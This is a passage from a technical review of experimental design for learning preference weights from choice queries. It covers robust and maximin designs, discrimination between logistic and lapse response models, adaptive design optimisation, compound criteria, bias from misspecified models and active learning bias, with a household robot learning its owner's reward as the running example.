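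Their method has no response probabilities. It starts with a set of possible weights, such as all those between −1 and 1, and each answer removes some of them. If the person picks A over B, the remaining weights must satisfy

w·(x_A − x_B) ≥ −ε, with ε ≥ 0

Here x_A and x_B are the features of the two options, and ε allows for an inconsistent answer, in which the person picks the option with the lower reward. Each answer has its own ε, and the sum of these ε values can't exceed a budget Γ. A larger Γ rules out fewer weights and gives more cautious recommendations.

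Vayanos and colleagues consider two ways to recommend an option once the answers are in. One is to maximise its worst-case utility, which is its lowest reward over the remaining weights. The other is to minimise its worst-case regret, which is the most that the person could lose by getting it instead of the best available option. (This regret belongs to the system's choice, and has nothing to do with the regret model of human answers.)

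If the system can recommend any mixture of the options, asking questions provably never improves worst-case utility. The person might hold weights under which even the best mixture is poor, and no question can change that. Regret avoids this problem because recommending the best of a poor set causes no regret.

The system chooses queries that will let it make a recommendation with a good guarantee even if the answers are as unhelpful as possible. Choosing all the queries in advance is a large optimisation problem, and choosing ten took over two hours on average. If the system receives each answer before choosing the next query, it chooses each one as though it were the last, which takes less than a second.

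### How well the guarantees work

Vayanos and colleagues scaled worst-case utility so that 0 is the level guaranteed without any queries and 1 is the level guaranteed when the weights are known. With queries fixed in advance, one well-chosen query reached 0.62, while ten random ones reached 0.56. When the system could choose each query based on earlier answers, it reached 0.91 after ten queries for the simulated person with the worst result out of 50. Random queries reached 0.54, and the best of four earlier active methods reached 0.50.

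The methods' recommendations differed less than their guarantees. After ten queries, the robust method's recommendation ranked 4.3 on average in the simulated person's true order of preference. An earlier method by Sauré and Vielma, which updates a probability distribution over the weights, did slightly better, at 4.0. In the worst case, the robust method's recommendation ranked about 14th and Sauré and Vielma's about 19th. The robust method was also ahead on average across all lengths from one to ten queries. So it mainly improves bad outcomes, and a designer who cares about typical outcomes gains little from it after ten queries.

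The choice between utility and regret also changes which queries are best. Queries chosen to minimise regret reduced worst-case regret to 53% of its level without any questions, compared with 58% for queries chosen for utility. But the regret-minimising queries guaranteed a utility of only 0.75, compared with 0.84.

The housing application used records of 22,165 people to construct 25 candidate policies. Each had 17 features describing its effectiveness, its fairness and how easy it was to explain. After seven adaptive queries, all answered by simulated officials, the system always recommended the best policy if the answers contained no errors, and one of the best six if they contained some.

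Vayanos and colleagues also tested the method with the wrong noise level, by setting Γ from an assumed standard deviation for the errors and simulating people with a different one. With adaptive queries, the rank of the recommended policy changed by about half a place on average, and worst-case regret barely changed. With queries fixed in advance, the rank changed by 2.4 places. They conclude that the method is quite robust, but the true standard deviations differed from the assumed ones (0, 2.5 and 5 percent) by only half a percentage point. Ghosal and colleagues, by contrast, tested values of β that were wrong by a factor of ten.

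The test also left out lapses, which could do more damage. With a standard deviation of 2.5 percent and ten queries, Γ is about 0.14. If the person presses the wrong button on a query where the rewards differ by 0.2, that answer alone exceeds this budget, and the system permanently discards the true weights. Vayanos and colleagues describe an earlier method by Bertsimas and O'Hair that limits the number of inconsistent answers instead of their total size. They consider it too conservative because it allows for large errors that they think unlikely. But people who sometimes answer without looking can make large errors, so a method used with them should allow for those errors.

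### Precision or regret

Maximin efficiency measures how precisely the answers will determine w in the worst case over response models. Worst-case regret, as Vayanos and colleagues use it, instead takes the worst case over w and relies on a single assumption about the size of people's errors.

D-optimal and regret-minimising designs can use different queries even when everyone agrees on the response model. Suppose that all the movements available to the household robot pass equally close to the table edge. The owner's weight on clearance then can't affect which movement is best. A D-optimal design still uses queries to estimate that weight, because its criterion includes precision about every weight, but a regret-minimising design does not.

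Regret is the better criterion if the designer can list the behaviours the machine will choose between. Otherwise, any weight in the learned reward might matter, so precision is the safer aim.

### When the worst case is implausible

The usual objection to maximin designs is that an unlikely model can largely determine the design. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* notes that maximin designs are often close to a combination of the best designs for the most extreme parameter values, which may have very low probability. Guarding against those values can make the design much worse for other values.

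For example, suppose the designer is almost certain that β is 1 or 2, but adds β = 10 to the list because it has a 1 percent chance of being right. The maximin design now devotes almost half the queries to options about 0.25 metres per second apart, and those queries help little if β is 1 or 2. The guaranteed efficiency falls from 84 to 48 percent, so the designer needs 2.1 times as many queries as the best design instead of 1.19 times. Averaging the logarithms of the efficiencies, with a weight of 1 percent on β = 10, would assign only about 1 percent of the queries to that value.

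The simplest response is to prune the list before optimising. In this example, 20 pilot queries with a difference of 0.25 would usually be enough to distinguish β = 2 from β = 10. An owner with β = 10 would pick the better option about 18 times, and one with β = 2 about 12 times. Twelve correct answers are roughly 3,000 times as likely under β = 2 as under β = 10, so the designer could then drop β = 10 and spend the rest of the budget at 1.66.

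If the unknown is a continuous range, the designer can choose bounds that hold with a given probability instead of covering every conceivable value. Vayanos and colleagues, for example, set their error budget Γ so that the errors should stay within it with 90 percent probability. The guarantee then holds only with that probability, which the designer has to state. Their formula makes the budget grow with the square root of the number of queries, but the total error can grow linearly. If people make fresh errors on every query, the total could exceed the budget on average after about 60 closely matched queries, so the formula suits short questionnaires better than long ones.

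A designer may be unable to drop an extreme, unlikely model but also unwilling to accept the full loss of efficiency under the other models that comes from protecting against it. The designer can then combine the two criteria by setting a minimum efficiency for the extreme model and doing as well as possible under the others. The table shows the effect in the example with β = 10.

| Minimum efficiency if β = 10 | Queries needed if β = 1 or 2 | Queries needed if β = 10 |
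|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 × | about 26,000 × |
| 20% | 1.45 × | 5 × |
| As high as for the others (maximin) | 2.10 × | 2.10 × |

Setting a minimum is equivalent to choosing a weight. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes a theorem by Cook and Wong that, under the usual regularity conditions, varying the weight in a compound criterion gives the same efficient designs as varying the minimum. *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (2025) proves a similar result for limits on the bias from a slightly wrong model, which a later section covers. The minimum is usually easier to choose, because a designer can say how many extra queries they would accept if β turned out to be 10, but may struggle to justify a weight of 5 percent rather than 10 percent.

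## Choosing queries that tell response models apart

Averaged and maximin designs limit the harm from not knowing which response model is true. A discrimination design uses some of the queries to learn which one is. The queries that best separate two models may provide little information about the reward, so the designer has to decide how many to use for discrimination.

### Making the rival's best fit as bad as possible

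A good test of two response models uses queries whose answers the wrong model can't match at any parameter setting. It isn't enough for the models to predict different answers at their assumed parameter values, because the analyst then fits both models to the answers collected, and the wrong one can often match them with other values.

Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov turned this idea into a criterion called T-optimality in 1975. Atkinson and Bogacka (2011), in *Optimum Designs for the Equality of Parameters in Enzyme Inhibition Kinetic Models*, describe how it works. The designer treats one model as true, guesses its parameters, and fits the rival to its predictions. The score of a design is the mismatch that remains:

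T = min over θ of Σ sᵢ [f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ, θ)]²

Here f is the true model's prediction, g is the rival's prediction with parameters θ, and sᵢ is the share of measurements taken at xᵢ. The T-optimal design maximizes this smallest mismatch. For example, if the true curve is a parabola and the rival is a flat line, the design takes half the measurements where the parabola is highest and half where it is lowest.

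T-optimality suits measurements with normal errors of constant variance, and answers to preference queries aren't like that. A gap of five percentage points means little near 50 percent but a great deal near 100 percent, where mistakes are rare. López-Fidalgo, Tommasi and Trandafir (2007), in *An optimal experimental design criterion for discriminating between non-normal models*, therefore replaced the squared gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true model gives an answer probability p and the rival gives it q, the divergence is

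K(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

K is the average amount by which one answer raises the log odds in favour of the true model, so ln 10 / K is the typical number of answers needed to reach odds of ten to one. If p is 94.8 percent and q is 99.75 percent, one answer provides 22 times as much evidence as it would if p were 55 percent and q were 50 percent.

A KL-optimal design maximises

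min over θ of Σ sᵢ K(pᵢ, qᵢ(θ))

López-Fidalgo and Tommasi, in *Optimal experimental design for model selection*, connect this criterion to the power of the likelihood-ratio test, the standard way to compare two fitted models. They also give a simple algorithm for finding the design:

1. Start with any design and fit the rival to the true model's predictions for it.
2. Find the query on which the fitted rival is most wrong, as measured by K.
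3. Shift a small share of the budget to that query.
4. Refit the rival and repeat, shifting smaller shares each time.

The search can stop when no query has a K above the design's average. *Optimally discriminating designs* (Tommasi, 2024) states the theorem behind this check. The theorem requires the rival model to have a single best fit. A design's KL-efficiency is the ratio of its score to the best possible score. Because evidence adds up over answers, the reciprocal of this ratio is how many times as many queries the design needs to provide the same evidence as the best design.

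### Logistic answers or lapses

Suppose the robot's designer wants to know whether the owner follows the logistic model or lapses on 10 percent of queries. A query with one clearly better option seems a natural test, because an owner who isn't lapsing should almost never get it wrong. With βw = 1 and a speed difference of 6 metres per second, the logistic model predicts that the owner picks the better option 99.75 percent of the time, and the lapse model predicts 94.8 percent. If the designer knew βw, about 21 answers from a lapsing owner would typically give odds of ten to one in favour of the lapse model.

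But the designer doesn't know βw. A logistic model with u = 2.9 also predicts 94.8 percent, so lowering βw from 1 to 0.48 can explain the mistakes. The robot can't rule out an attentive owner who cares less about speed, however many times it repeats this query.

Adding a moderate query makes it possible to tell the two models apart. At a difference of 2, the owner with lapses picks the better option 84 percent of the time, whereas a logistic owner with βw = 0.48 would do so only 72 percent of the time. No single value of βw lets the logistic model fit both queries. In the KL-optimal design with differences of up to 6, about 57 percent of the queries have a difference of 2 and 43 percent have a difference of 6. The best-fitting logistic model under this design has βw = 0.62. It predicts 78 percent instead of 84 for the moderate query, and 97.7 percent instead of 94.8 for the easy one.

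Because these errors are small, reaching odds of ten to one takes about 170 answers, eight times as many as when βw is known. If the robot could show differences of up to 12, about 38 answers would be enough, because a logistic model that fit the mistakes at 12 would predict answers to the moderate queries badly.

The result also depends on which model the designer treats as true. Suppose the owner is attentive and the rival model has a fixed lapse rate of 10 percent. The rival model then predicts at most 95 percent correct answers, whatever the value of βw, so easy queries alone can rule it out. The table gives the typical number of answers needed to reach odds of ten to one.

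| Design | Owner is attentive | Owner lapses on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All queries at 6 | 56 | never |
| 57% at 2, 43% at 6 | 130 | 170 |

A designer who assumed an attentive owner would choose a design close to the first row, which is useless if the owner lapses. López-Fidalgo and Tommasi call the need to assume a true model "annoying". The designer can reduce the problem by calculating each design's efficiency under each model, then choosing the design with the highest average or the highest minimum. Both remedies are also used for uncertainty about estimation.

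Another approach is to put both models inside a larger one and estimate the extra parameter as precisely as possible. Here that parameter would be the lapse rate, with zero giving the ordinary logistic model. A design that does this is called Ds-optimal. López-Fidalgo and Tommasi warn that it can differ greatly from the KL-optimal design, and that no one has shown in general that it makes the usual tests more powerful. In Atkinson and Bogacka's enzyme example, a Ds-optimal design was 98 percent efficient for discrimination when the two models were close and 88 percent when they were further apart.

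### Information about the model from the next answer

T- and KL-optimality need a guess at the true model's parameters. The Bayesian approach uses the designer's belief about them instead, and doesn't treat either model as true. George Box and William Hill introduced an early version in 1967. The modern one scores a query by the mutual information between the model's identity and the answer:

information about the model = H(answer) − Σ πₘ H(answer | m)

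As before, H is entropy and πₘ is the current probability of model m. The designer predicts the answer under each model by averaging over the values of w that are plausible under that model. The score is high when each model gives one answer high probability and that answer differs between models. It is the joint gain described earlier without the part about w.

Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung point out in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People* that this score works for any number of models, whereas some older criteria compare them two at a time. Psychologists use the score in a loop like the robot's query loop and call the procedure adaptive design optimisation.

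In the lapse example, the procedure finds the moderate query by itself. Suppose β is 1, w is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2, and the two models start with equal probability. The first query has the largest difference available, 6 metres per second. If the owner makes three mistakes in 40 such queries and the designer knows that w is 1, the odds in favour of lapses are about 1,400 to one. If the designer doesn't know w, the odds are only 3.4 to one, because a logistic owner with w = 0.5 would make two mistakes in 40 on average.

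At this point, the logistic model is plausible only if w is 0.5, but the model with lapses still allows all three values. Another easy query would barely help, since the models' predictions for it now differ by only two percentage points. The most informative difference falls to about 1.7, where the predictions differ by ten points. A designer who piloted only easy queries would have missed this and might have taken the three mistakes as strong evidence of lapses.

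The test compares only the models on the list. In pooled answers, for example, lapses and a minority who dislike speed can produce the same ceiling, so if the list omits mixed logit, an analyst may mistake the minority's answers for lapses.

### Adaptive tests with people

Cavagnaro and colleagues were the first to use this method in experiments with people. They wanted to find out whether the chance of remembering a word falls over time along a power, exponential or hyperbolic curve. The curves look so similar that decades of experiments had not distinguished them.

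Participants saw six words, read other words aloud for 1 to 40 seconds to prevent rehearsal, and then typed the original words they remembered. Each participant did this nine times at each of three delays, which the algorithm chose. Each experiment tested five people in turn, and the algorithm updated its probabilities after each person. Cavagnaro and colleagues ran the experiment four times, each time with five new people and equal starting probabilities for the three curves.

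| Experiment | Power | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 53% | 38% |
| 2 | 89% | 3% | 9% |
| 3 | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| 4 | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

Two experiments favoured the power curve and two were inconclusive. The algorithm chose sensible delays, starting with 1, 7 and 12 seconds, where the power curve predicted a much steeper fall than the others, and later adding delays of around 35 seconds. But after two participants, the second experiment gave the power curve a probability of 91 percent, while the third gave the hyperbolic curve 57 percent. Cavagnaro and colleagues attribute the difference to the second participant in each experiment, one of whom remembered more words than the other, especially after the longest delay.

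The method used each person's results as prior knowledge about the next, so differences between people could be mistaken for evidence about the curve's shape. The same problem would affect a system that pools answers from crowdworkers, but not a robot that learns from one owner. All four experiments used adaptive designs, so they don't measure how many trials the method saves over a fixed design.

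The same approach can separate theories of risky choice, where the questions are closer to preference queries. In *Using computer adaptive methods to select the next query*, Gonzalez describes work with Cavagnaro, Myung and Pitt that used choices between gambles to compare expected utility, weighted expected utility, and the original and cumulative versions of prospect theory. The method could tell these theories apart in simulations in which each simulated person was programmed to follow one of them.

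Daniel Golovin, Andreas Krause and Debajyoti Ray proposed a different rule in 2010. Ray and colleagues later used it to study risky choices, under the name BROAD. The rule treats each combination of a theory and its parameters as a hypothesis, and links every pair of hypotheses that belong to different theories. It then picks the question whose answer should break the most links, giving more weight to links between probable hypotheses. Hypotheses within the same theory aren't linked, so the rule doesn't choose questions to tell them apart.

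### What the test costs

Using a query to test the response model means giving up information about the reward that another query would have provided. Under the logistic model with βw = 1, the easy query at 6 is only 20 percent efficient for learning w. If the owner lapses, its efficiency falls to about 1 percent, because nearly all the mistakes are lapses. The moderate query at 2 is 96 percent efficient for an attentive owner and almost ideal for a lapsing one.

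The test therefore adds fewer queries than its length suggests, because its answers also provide information about w. If the owner lapses, the test takes 170 answers, which provide as much information about w as 97 ideal queries, so it adds about 73 queries. If the owner is attentive, 130 answers are enough, and they provide as much information as about 82 ideal queries, so the test adds about 48.

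Testing can require even fewer additional measurements when the same measurements serve both to estimate parameters and to discriminate between models. Atkinson and Bogacka's example tests whether two parameters that govern how a drug slows an enzyme are equal. The best designs for estimation and discrimination both use four combinations of concentrations, at similar levels. The estimation design takes a quarter of its measurements at each combination, while the discrimination design takes about half at one and only 9 percent at another. The discrimination design was still 78 percent efficient for estimation, and the estimation design was 72 percent efficient for discrimination. A conventional grid of 121 combinations was 5 percent efficient for estimation and 1 percent for discrimination, because most of it lay where the drug had almost stopped the reaction.

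The robot doesn't get this benefit, because half of its test consists of queries that teach it little about w. The abstract of *Optimal designs for both model discrimination and parameter estimation* warns more generally that designs that are best for discrimination may be inadequate for estimation.

### Combining the two aims

Pukelsheim and Rosenberger (1993), in *Experimental Designs for Model Discrimination*, discuss three ways to serve several aims with one design. The designer can add queries to an existing design, optimise a mixture of the criteria for those aims, or optimise one criterion while guaranteeing a minimum efficiency for the others.

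The mixture is usually a weighted product of efficiencies:

score = (estimation efficiency)^(1 − κ) × (discrimination efficiency)^κ

This compound criterion gives discrimination a weight κ, from 0 to 1. It is Atkinson's DT-optimality if the second factor is T-efficiency, and DKL-optimality if the second factor is KL-efficiency, which suits preference answers. Because the score is a product, a design with zero efficiency for either aim scores zero unless that aim has no weight. The logarithm of the score is a weighted average of the log efficiencies, so the designer can search for the best design in the same way as for a model-averaged one.

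May and Tommasi (2011), in *Model selection and parameter estimation in non-linear nested models*, extend the criterion to a list of models in which each is a special case of the next. The product then includes an estimation efficiency for every model and a discrimination efficiency for every neighbouring pair. For example, the list could start with the logistic model, followed by one that adds lapses, and then one that also adds a habit of favouring the first option.

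### Choosing the weight from a plot

Because a single weight, such as 0.3, is hard to interpret on its own, the designer can compute the best design for each of a range of weights and plot the designs' estimation efficiency against their discrimination efficiency. The resulting curve shows how much of one kind of efficiency the designer must give up to gain more of the other.

Mixing queries at differences of 2 and 6 in various proportions is a good approximation for the robot. The table gives the estimation efficiency for an attentive owner and the discrimination efficiency for an owner who lapses.

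| Share of queries at 6 | Estimation efficiency | Discrimination efficiency | Answers for odds of ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 0% | never |
| 10% | 88% | 42% | 400 |
| 20% | 81% | 72% | 230 |
| 30% | 73% | 91% | 180 |
| 43% | 63% | 100% | 170 |

The first few easy queries are by far the most valuable. Raising their share from zero to 20 percent lowers estimation efficiency by 15 percentage points but raises discrimination efficiency by 72. Going from 30 to 43 percent lowers estimation efficiency by another 10 points and raises discrimination efficiency by only 9. A designer who cares about both aims should therefore make between 20 and 30 percent of the queries easy.

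One way to pick a single point on the curve is to choose the design for which the two efficiencies are equal. For the robot, that design has about 23 percent easy queries. Both efficiencies are then close to 78 percent, so each aim needs about 1.3 times as many queries as it would with its own best design. Lecture notes from the LTCC, a London centre that teaches mathematics to doctoral students, use this rule for an experiment on two consecutive chemical reactions. One aim is to estimate all the parameters, and the other is to estimate only the orders of the reactions, which determine the form of the equations. The two efficiency curves cross at a weight of 0.73, where both efficiencies are about 96 percent, so the compromise loses little efficiency for either aim.

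Equal weights don't generally give equal efficiencies. For the robot, κ = 0.5 makes about 33 percent of the queries easy, with an estimation efficiency of 71 percent and a discrimination efficiency of 95 percent. Equal efficiencies require a κ of about 0.26. This is a good reason to look at the plot before choosing a weight.

Alternatively, the designer can set a minimum efficiency for learning w. If the minimum is 80 percent, the robot can use about 20 percent of its queries for the easy choice, and will reach odds of ten to one after roughly 230 answers.

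The plot should show estimation efficiency separately for each model, because an average can hide a design's poor performance on one of them. Waterhouse compared four methods of designing for both discrimination and estimation when the candidate models were a straight line and the Emax model, a curve that levels off and often describes the effect of a drug dose. Three of the methods were 86 to 90 percent efficient for discrimination and 92 to 100 percent efficient for estimating the curve, but only 67 or 68 percent efficient for estimating the line.

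### Testing first and estimating afterwards

The designer can also run a test first and then use the best design for the model it selects. This works well when the test is short. In the earlier example, telling β = 2 from β = 10 took about 20 queries, after which the designer could concentrate on the right range. The approach works badly for lapses, because testing for them could use up the whole budget before the second stage.

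A strict two-stage plan also commits the designer to whichever model wins the first stage. If that stage ends at odds of ten to one and the designer's probabilities are accurate, the wrong model still wins about one time in eleven, and the second stage might then contain no queries that could reveal the mistake. It is safer to shift gradually from discrimination to estimation. *Robust discrimination designs* (Wiens, 2009) studies sequential designs that do this, putting more emphasis on estimation as one model becomes favoured. The paper also allows each model to be only approximately right, and chooses queries that separate the models even in the worst case, when the errors in both make them hardest to tell apart.

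May and Tommasi give an explicit rule for the change. After each batch of answers, the analyst tests the models and records which one the tests select. The weight on estimating under each model is the square of the proportion of batches in which the tests have selected it, and discrimination gets the rest. With two models, the weights develop as follows:

| Batches won by each model | Weight on estimation | Weight on discrimination |
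|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 and 3 | 58% | 42% |
| 9 and 1 | 82% | 18% |

If the tests have selected the same model every time, the weight on discrimination shrinks with each batch but never reaches zero. May and Tommasi prove that the procedure selects the true model with probability approaching 1, and that the design approaches the D-optimal one for that model. Both results describe long experiments with large batches and assume that the true model is on the list. A session of 50 robot queries is much too short to rely on them.

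Whether to test depends on what the designer would do with the result. When β is known, ignoring lapses does little harm to the choice of queries, as the cross-efficiency table showed, but it does more harm to the interpretation of the answers. A logistic model fitted to the lapsing owner's answers gives w = 0.81 instead of 1 when every query is at 2.40, and 0.48 when every query is at 6.

The designer can avoid much of this error without a formal test by always fitting a model with an unknown lapse rate and including some easy queries to estimate it. The analyst then doesn't have to choose between models. A test makes more sense when the rival models lead to different recommendations and no manageable larger model contains them both.

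### Queries that change how people choose

All these methods assume that the owner chooses in the same way whatever the queries are. If the queries affect how people choose, a discrimination design may partly create the behaviour it detects.

The 2018 study of 106 people raised this concern, and the larger German study of 2024 tested it. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues randomly assigned people to either a utility design or a mixed design that averaged over the utility and regret models. They ran this comparison separately for the Baltic and North Sea coasts, with 800 to 990 people in each of the four groups. Each person made 12 choices between two protection plans and the current measures. The choices needed a third option because the two models are equivalent when there are only two options.

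If the designs affected how people chose, the flexible regret model should have improved more on the utility model in the mixed design. The table shows the improvement in log-likelihood, a measure of fit.

| Coast | Utility design | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|
| Baltic | 2 | 8 |
| North Sea | 0 | 1 |

The Baltic results are in the expected direction, but the North Sea results show almost no difference. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues found no clear evidence that the design as a whole had an effect. However, neither design was built for regret alone, and one that was might have had a stronger effect.

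To analyse individual queries, they then randomly split each person's 12 choices into two halves, fitted a utility model to one half and a strong regret model to the other, and added the two log-likelihoods. After 25,000 repetitions, they could estimate whether each query fitted better in the utility half or the regret half. Comparing each person's answers with their own answers to other queries helped avoid confusing differences in taste with differences in how people choose.

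Some queries did favour one model. In the utility design, three of the 48 queries favoured utility on both coasts and one favoured regret on both. Results for the two coasts correlated at 0.54 across all the queries in that design, so the pattern wasn't just noise. In the mixed design, the correlation was only 0.29. Assigning the consistent queries to the model they favoured improved the log-likelihood by an average of 13 points in the utility design and 3.5 in the mixed design. These are small gains for datasets of around 10,000 choices, and van Cranenburgh and colleagues found no feature that the queries had in common.

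A designer therefore can't yet predict which queries will favour which model. In slides on the study, van Cranenburgh and colleagues warn that a researcher could in theory choose queries to get a desired result. An algorithm that searches for queries on which two models disagree could accidentally skew the result if it repeatedly selected a few queries that push people towards one way of choosing.

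Using many different queries reduces this risk. If a few queries provide most of the evidence for one model, the designer should check whether the conclusion holds without them and whether new queries support it. When testing for lapses, it makes sense to scatter the easy queries among the moderate ones, because a long run of obvious choices could make the owner bored and careless, and the test itself would then cause lapses.

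The German study also found that the estimated weights depended on the design, even though respondents were assigned to designs at random. In the utility model, the weight on cost was 38 percent larger in the utility design than in the mixed one on the Baltic coast, and 27 percent larger on the North Sea coast. A difference in the overall consistency of the answers can't explain the Baltic result, because the weights on wider beaches and higher dykes were smaller in the utility design. But the design may not have changed how people chose. The fitted models used the same weights for everyone, and a model that leaves out differences between people can produce different estimates from different sets of queries, even if each person would answer any query the same way under both designs.

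## Designing when no model on the list is right

The methods so far protect the designer only if some model on the list is true. If none is, the estimates converge to the weights that best fit the answers collected, and those weights depend on the queries. In the earlier example of the lapsing owner, the true value of w was 1, but fitting a logistic model gave 0.81 or 0.48, depending on the spacing of the options. More answers would make either estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 1.

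### A straight line fitted to a curve

George Box and Norman Draper worked out what this means for design in 1959. They split the error of a fitted model's predictions into two parts:

average squared error = variance + squared bias

Variance comes from noise in the data and shrinks as data accumulate. Bias is the gap between the truth and what the model would predict after unlimited data from the same design, so collecting more data from that design does not reduce it.

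Suppose an experimenter takes n measurements at values of x between −1 and 1, with noise of variance σ², and fits a straight line. The truth also contains a curved term, cx². If the design is symmetric and m is its average value of x², the two parts, averaged over the whole range, are

variance = (σ²/n) × (1 + 1/(3m))
squared bias = c² × [(m − 1/3)² + 4/45]

| Where the measurements are | Variance (in units of σ²/n) | Squared bias (in units of c²) |
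|---|---|---|
| All at the two ends | 1.33 | 0.53 |
| 80% at the ends, 20% spread evenly | 1.38 | 0.37 |
| All spread evenly | 2.00 | 0.09 |

Putting every measurement at the ends gives the smallest variance but the largest bias of any symmetric design, because the fitted line meets the curve only at the ends. Spreading the measurements evenly takes 1.5 times as many to reach the same variance, but cuts the squared bias to a sixth. If c is half of σ, the even design has the smaller total error once there are more than six measurements.

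Box and Draper concluded that designers should worry mainly about bias. Even when variance and bias contribute equally to the error, the best value of m is about 0.39, which is close to the best value for bias alone (0.33) and far from the best value for variance alone (1).

Preference queries can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the household robot can move at 1 to 3 metres per second, and its owner likes 2 best, with a reward of −2(speed − 2)². The robot assumes that reward rises or falls steadily with speed, so it expects to learn most by comparing the slowest movement with the fastest. The owner dislikes both equally and picks each half the time, so the robot concludes that speed doesn't matter. It then chooses the same query again and grows more confident in its mistake with every answer. If it had offered 2 metres per second against 3, the owner would have picked the slower movement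 88 percent of the time.

### Allowing for departures from the model

A designer rarely knows what shape the model's error will take. In 1975, Peter Huber assumed only that the truth equals the fitted model plus an unknown function of limited average size, and looked for the design with the smallest worst-case error. Repeating measurements at a few points works badly under this assumption, because the unknown function could have a narrow spike at each point, which would ruin the fit while adding almost nothing to the function's average size. Huber's designs therefore cover the whole range, more densely towards the ends. Wiens has developed this approach much further. *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* takes a related approach, setting a limit on the worst-case bias and minimising the variance within that limit. All these methods require the designer to choose how large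 a departure from the model to allow, which can't be determined from the data of a sparse design.

William DuMouchel and Bradley Jones proposed a simpler safeguard in 1994, which Agboto, Li and Nachtsheim (2011) describe in *A Comparison of Three Approaches for Constructing Robust Experimental Designs*. The designer divides the terms of the formula into primary ones, which certainly matter, and potential ones, which probably don't. For the robot, speed and clearance would be primary, and the square of speed would be potential. The design then maximises

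det(XᵀX + K/τ²)

Here XᵀX is the Fisher information about all the terms when the noise has variance 1. K is a diagonal matrix with a 0 for each primary term and a 1 for each potential term, and τ is the size the designer expects the potential weights to have. Adding K/τ² treats the belief that these weights are small as if it were data.

Suppose the curved term in the straight-line example is a potential term with τ = 1, and ten measurements can be taken at −1, 0 or 1. The best design puts about 30 percent of them at 0, where an ordinary design for a line puts none. If τ is below 1/√n, the best design also puts none there, because the noise would hide a curve that small.

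DuMouchel and Jones's method needs only one determinant, whereas a model-averaged design needs one for every combination of terms, but their design can fail to estimate many of the possible models. Agboto and colleagues compared the two on experiments with five features at two levels each and eight measurements. When one unknown interaction was real, DuMouchel and Jones's design could estimate 40 percent of the possible models, while the averaged design could estimate all of them. With two real interactions, the figures were 9 and 82 percent. The gap was smaller in larger experiments (89 against 100 percent with eight features and 16 measurements), so averaging justifies the extra computing time mainly when few measurements are possible.

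### Active learning bias

A system that picks each query in response to earlier answers can end up with a very unrepresentative set of queries. This does no harm if the system's model is right, but fitting a wrong model to unrepresentative queries causes extra prediction error, called active learning bias. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) measured this bias for queries chosen by expected information gain in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*.

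Most of their results come from linear models, but they also ran a test on choices about risk. For this, they generated 200 gambles at random, each with some chance of winning money and otherwise a loss, and simulated people who could accept a gamble or refuse it. The learner assumed expected utility, in a version with one unknown, α:

value of gamble = p × G^α − (1 − p) × L^α

Here p is the chance of winning G, and L is the size of the possible loss. The value went into the usual logistic formula with β fixed at 1. The learner put 100 queries to each simulated person, choosing them either by expected information gain or at random from the 200 gambles. Sloman and colleagues then scored how well the learner predicted answers to all 200 gambles, and averaged the scores over 1,000 simulations.

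When the simulated people did maximise expected utility, both methods eventually predicted almost as well as the true model, and the adaptive one got there faster. In the second test, the people followed prospect theory, with distorted probabilities and losses that weighed up to twice as much as gains. Sloman and colleagues made sure that no value of α could reproduce this behaviour. The adaptive queries led to systematically worse predictions than random ones, and the predictions did not recover within the 100 queries. The gap tended to be larger when the model was further from the truth.

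One gamble shows why α cannot make up for the missing terms. An even chance of winning or losing $10 has a value of zero whatever α is, so the learner always predicts that a person will accept it half the time. Someone with α = 0.5 who counts losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains would accept it only 31 percent of the time. The learner has to explain such refusals by adjusting α, and the best adjustment differs from gamble to gamble.

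The model in this test was deliberately crude, with one unknown where the simulated people had three. The damage should be smaller for a designer who has listed loss aversion and distorted probabilities among the possible models. Still, the informative queries did worse here than queries that required no thought, so an informative query can be worse than a wasted one.

### Assuming more noise

Sloman and colleagues repeated the prospect-theory test with a learner that assumed noisier answers, setting β to 0.1 although the true value was still 1. This reduced the active learning bias. In a separate test, they fitted a straight-line logistic model to yes-or-no answers that followed a curve. Assuming more noise again reduced the bias but never eliminated it.

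Assuming more noise could help a learner in two ways: it could lead the learner to choose different queries, or to make less confident predictions from the same ones. Sloman and colleagues separated these effects in a linear problem, where the learner fitted a line to a quadratic curve and, in a second version, a quadratic to a cubic. Raising the assumed standard deviation of the noise from 100 to 1,000 removed the active learning bias. They then kept the queries the learner would have chosen at 100 and used 1,000 only for fitting. The improvement was nearly identical, so it came almost entirely from the less confident predictions.

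Sloman and colleagues' score penalises confident wrong predictions heavily, so a learner can improve it by making less confident predictions, even if its best guess about the weights is no better. A robot that uses the learned reward to choose a movement acts on that best guess. Assuming more noise would help the robot represent its uncertainty more accurately, which is useful if it can ask again or defer to its owner, but would not by itself make it choose a better movement. Sloman and colleagues also held the noise parameter fixed, so their results don't show what happens when the learner estimates it from the answers.

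### A worst case near the model

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, account for model error in the information gain itself. They treat the design problem as a game between the experimenter, who chooses a query, and an opponent called "nature", which chooses the true distribution of weights and answers to make that query as uninformative as possible. This differs from maximin over a finite list because nature can choose any distribution within a set distance of the assumed model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of evidence from the previous section. Without a limit on the distance, nature would make the answers unrelated to the weights, and no query would give any information about them.

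Abdulsamad and colleagues prove that the worst case has an exact formula. The gain that survives is a quantity called Sibson's mutual information:

robust gain = α/(α − 1) × log Σ [ E( P(answer | w)^α ) ]^(1/α)

The sum runs over the possible answers, and E is the average over the current belief about w. The allowed distance determines α, which lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the α in the gambles. At α = 1 the formula becomes ordinary expected information gain. For α slightly below 1, it is roughly the ordinary gain minus (1 − α)/2 times the variance of the gain, so queries that might be very informative but might also be misleading score lower.

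The same argument yields a new rule for updating beliefs:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w)^α × P(w)

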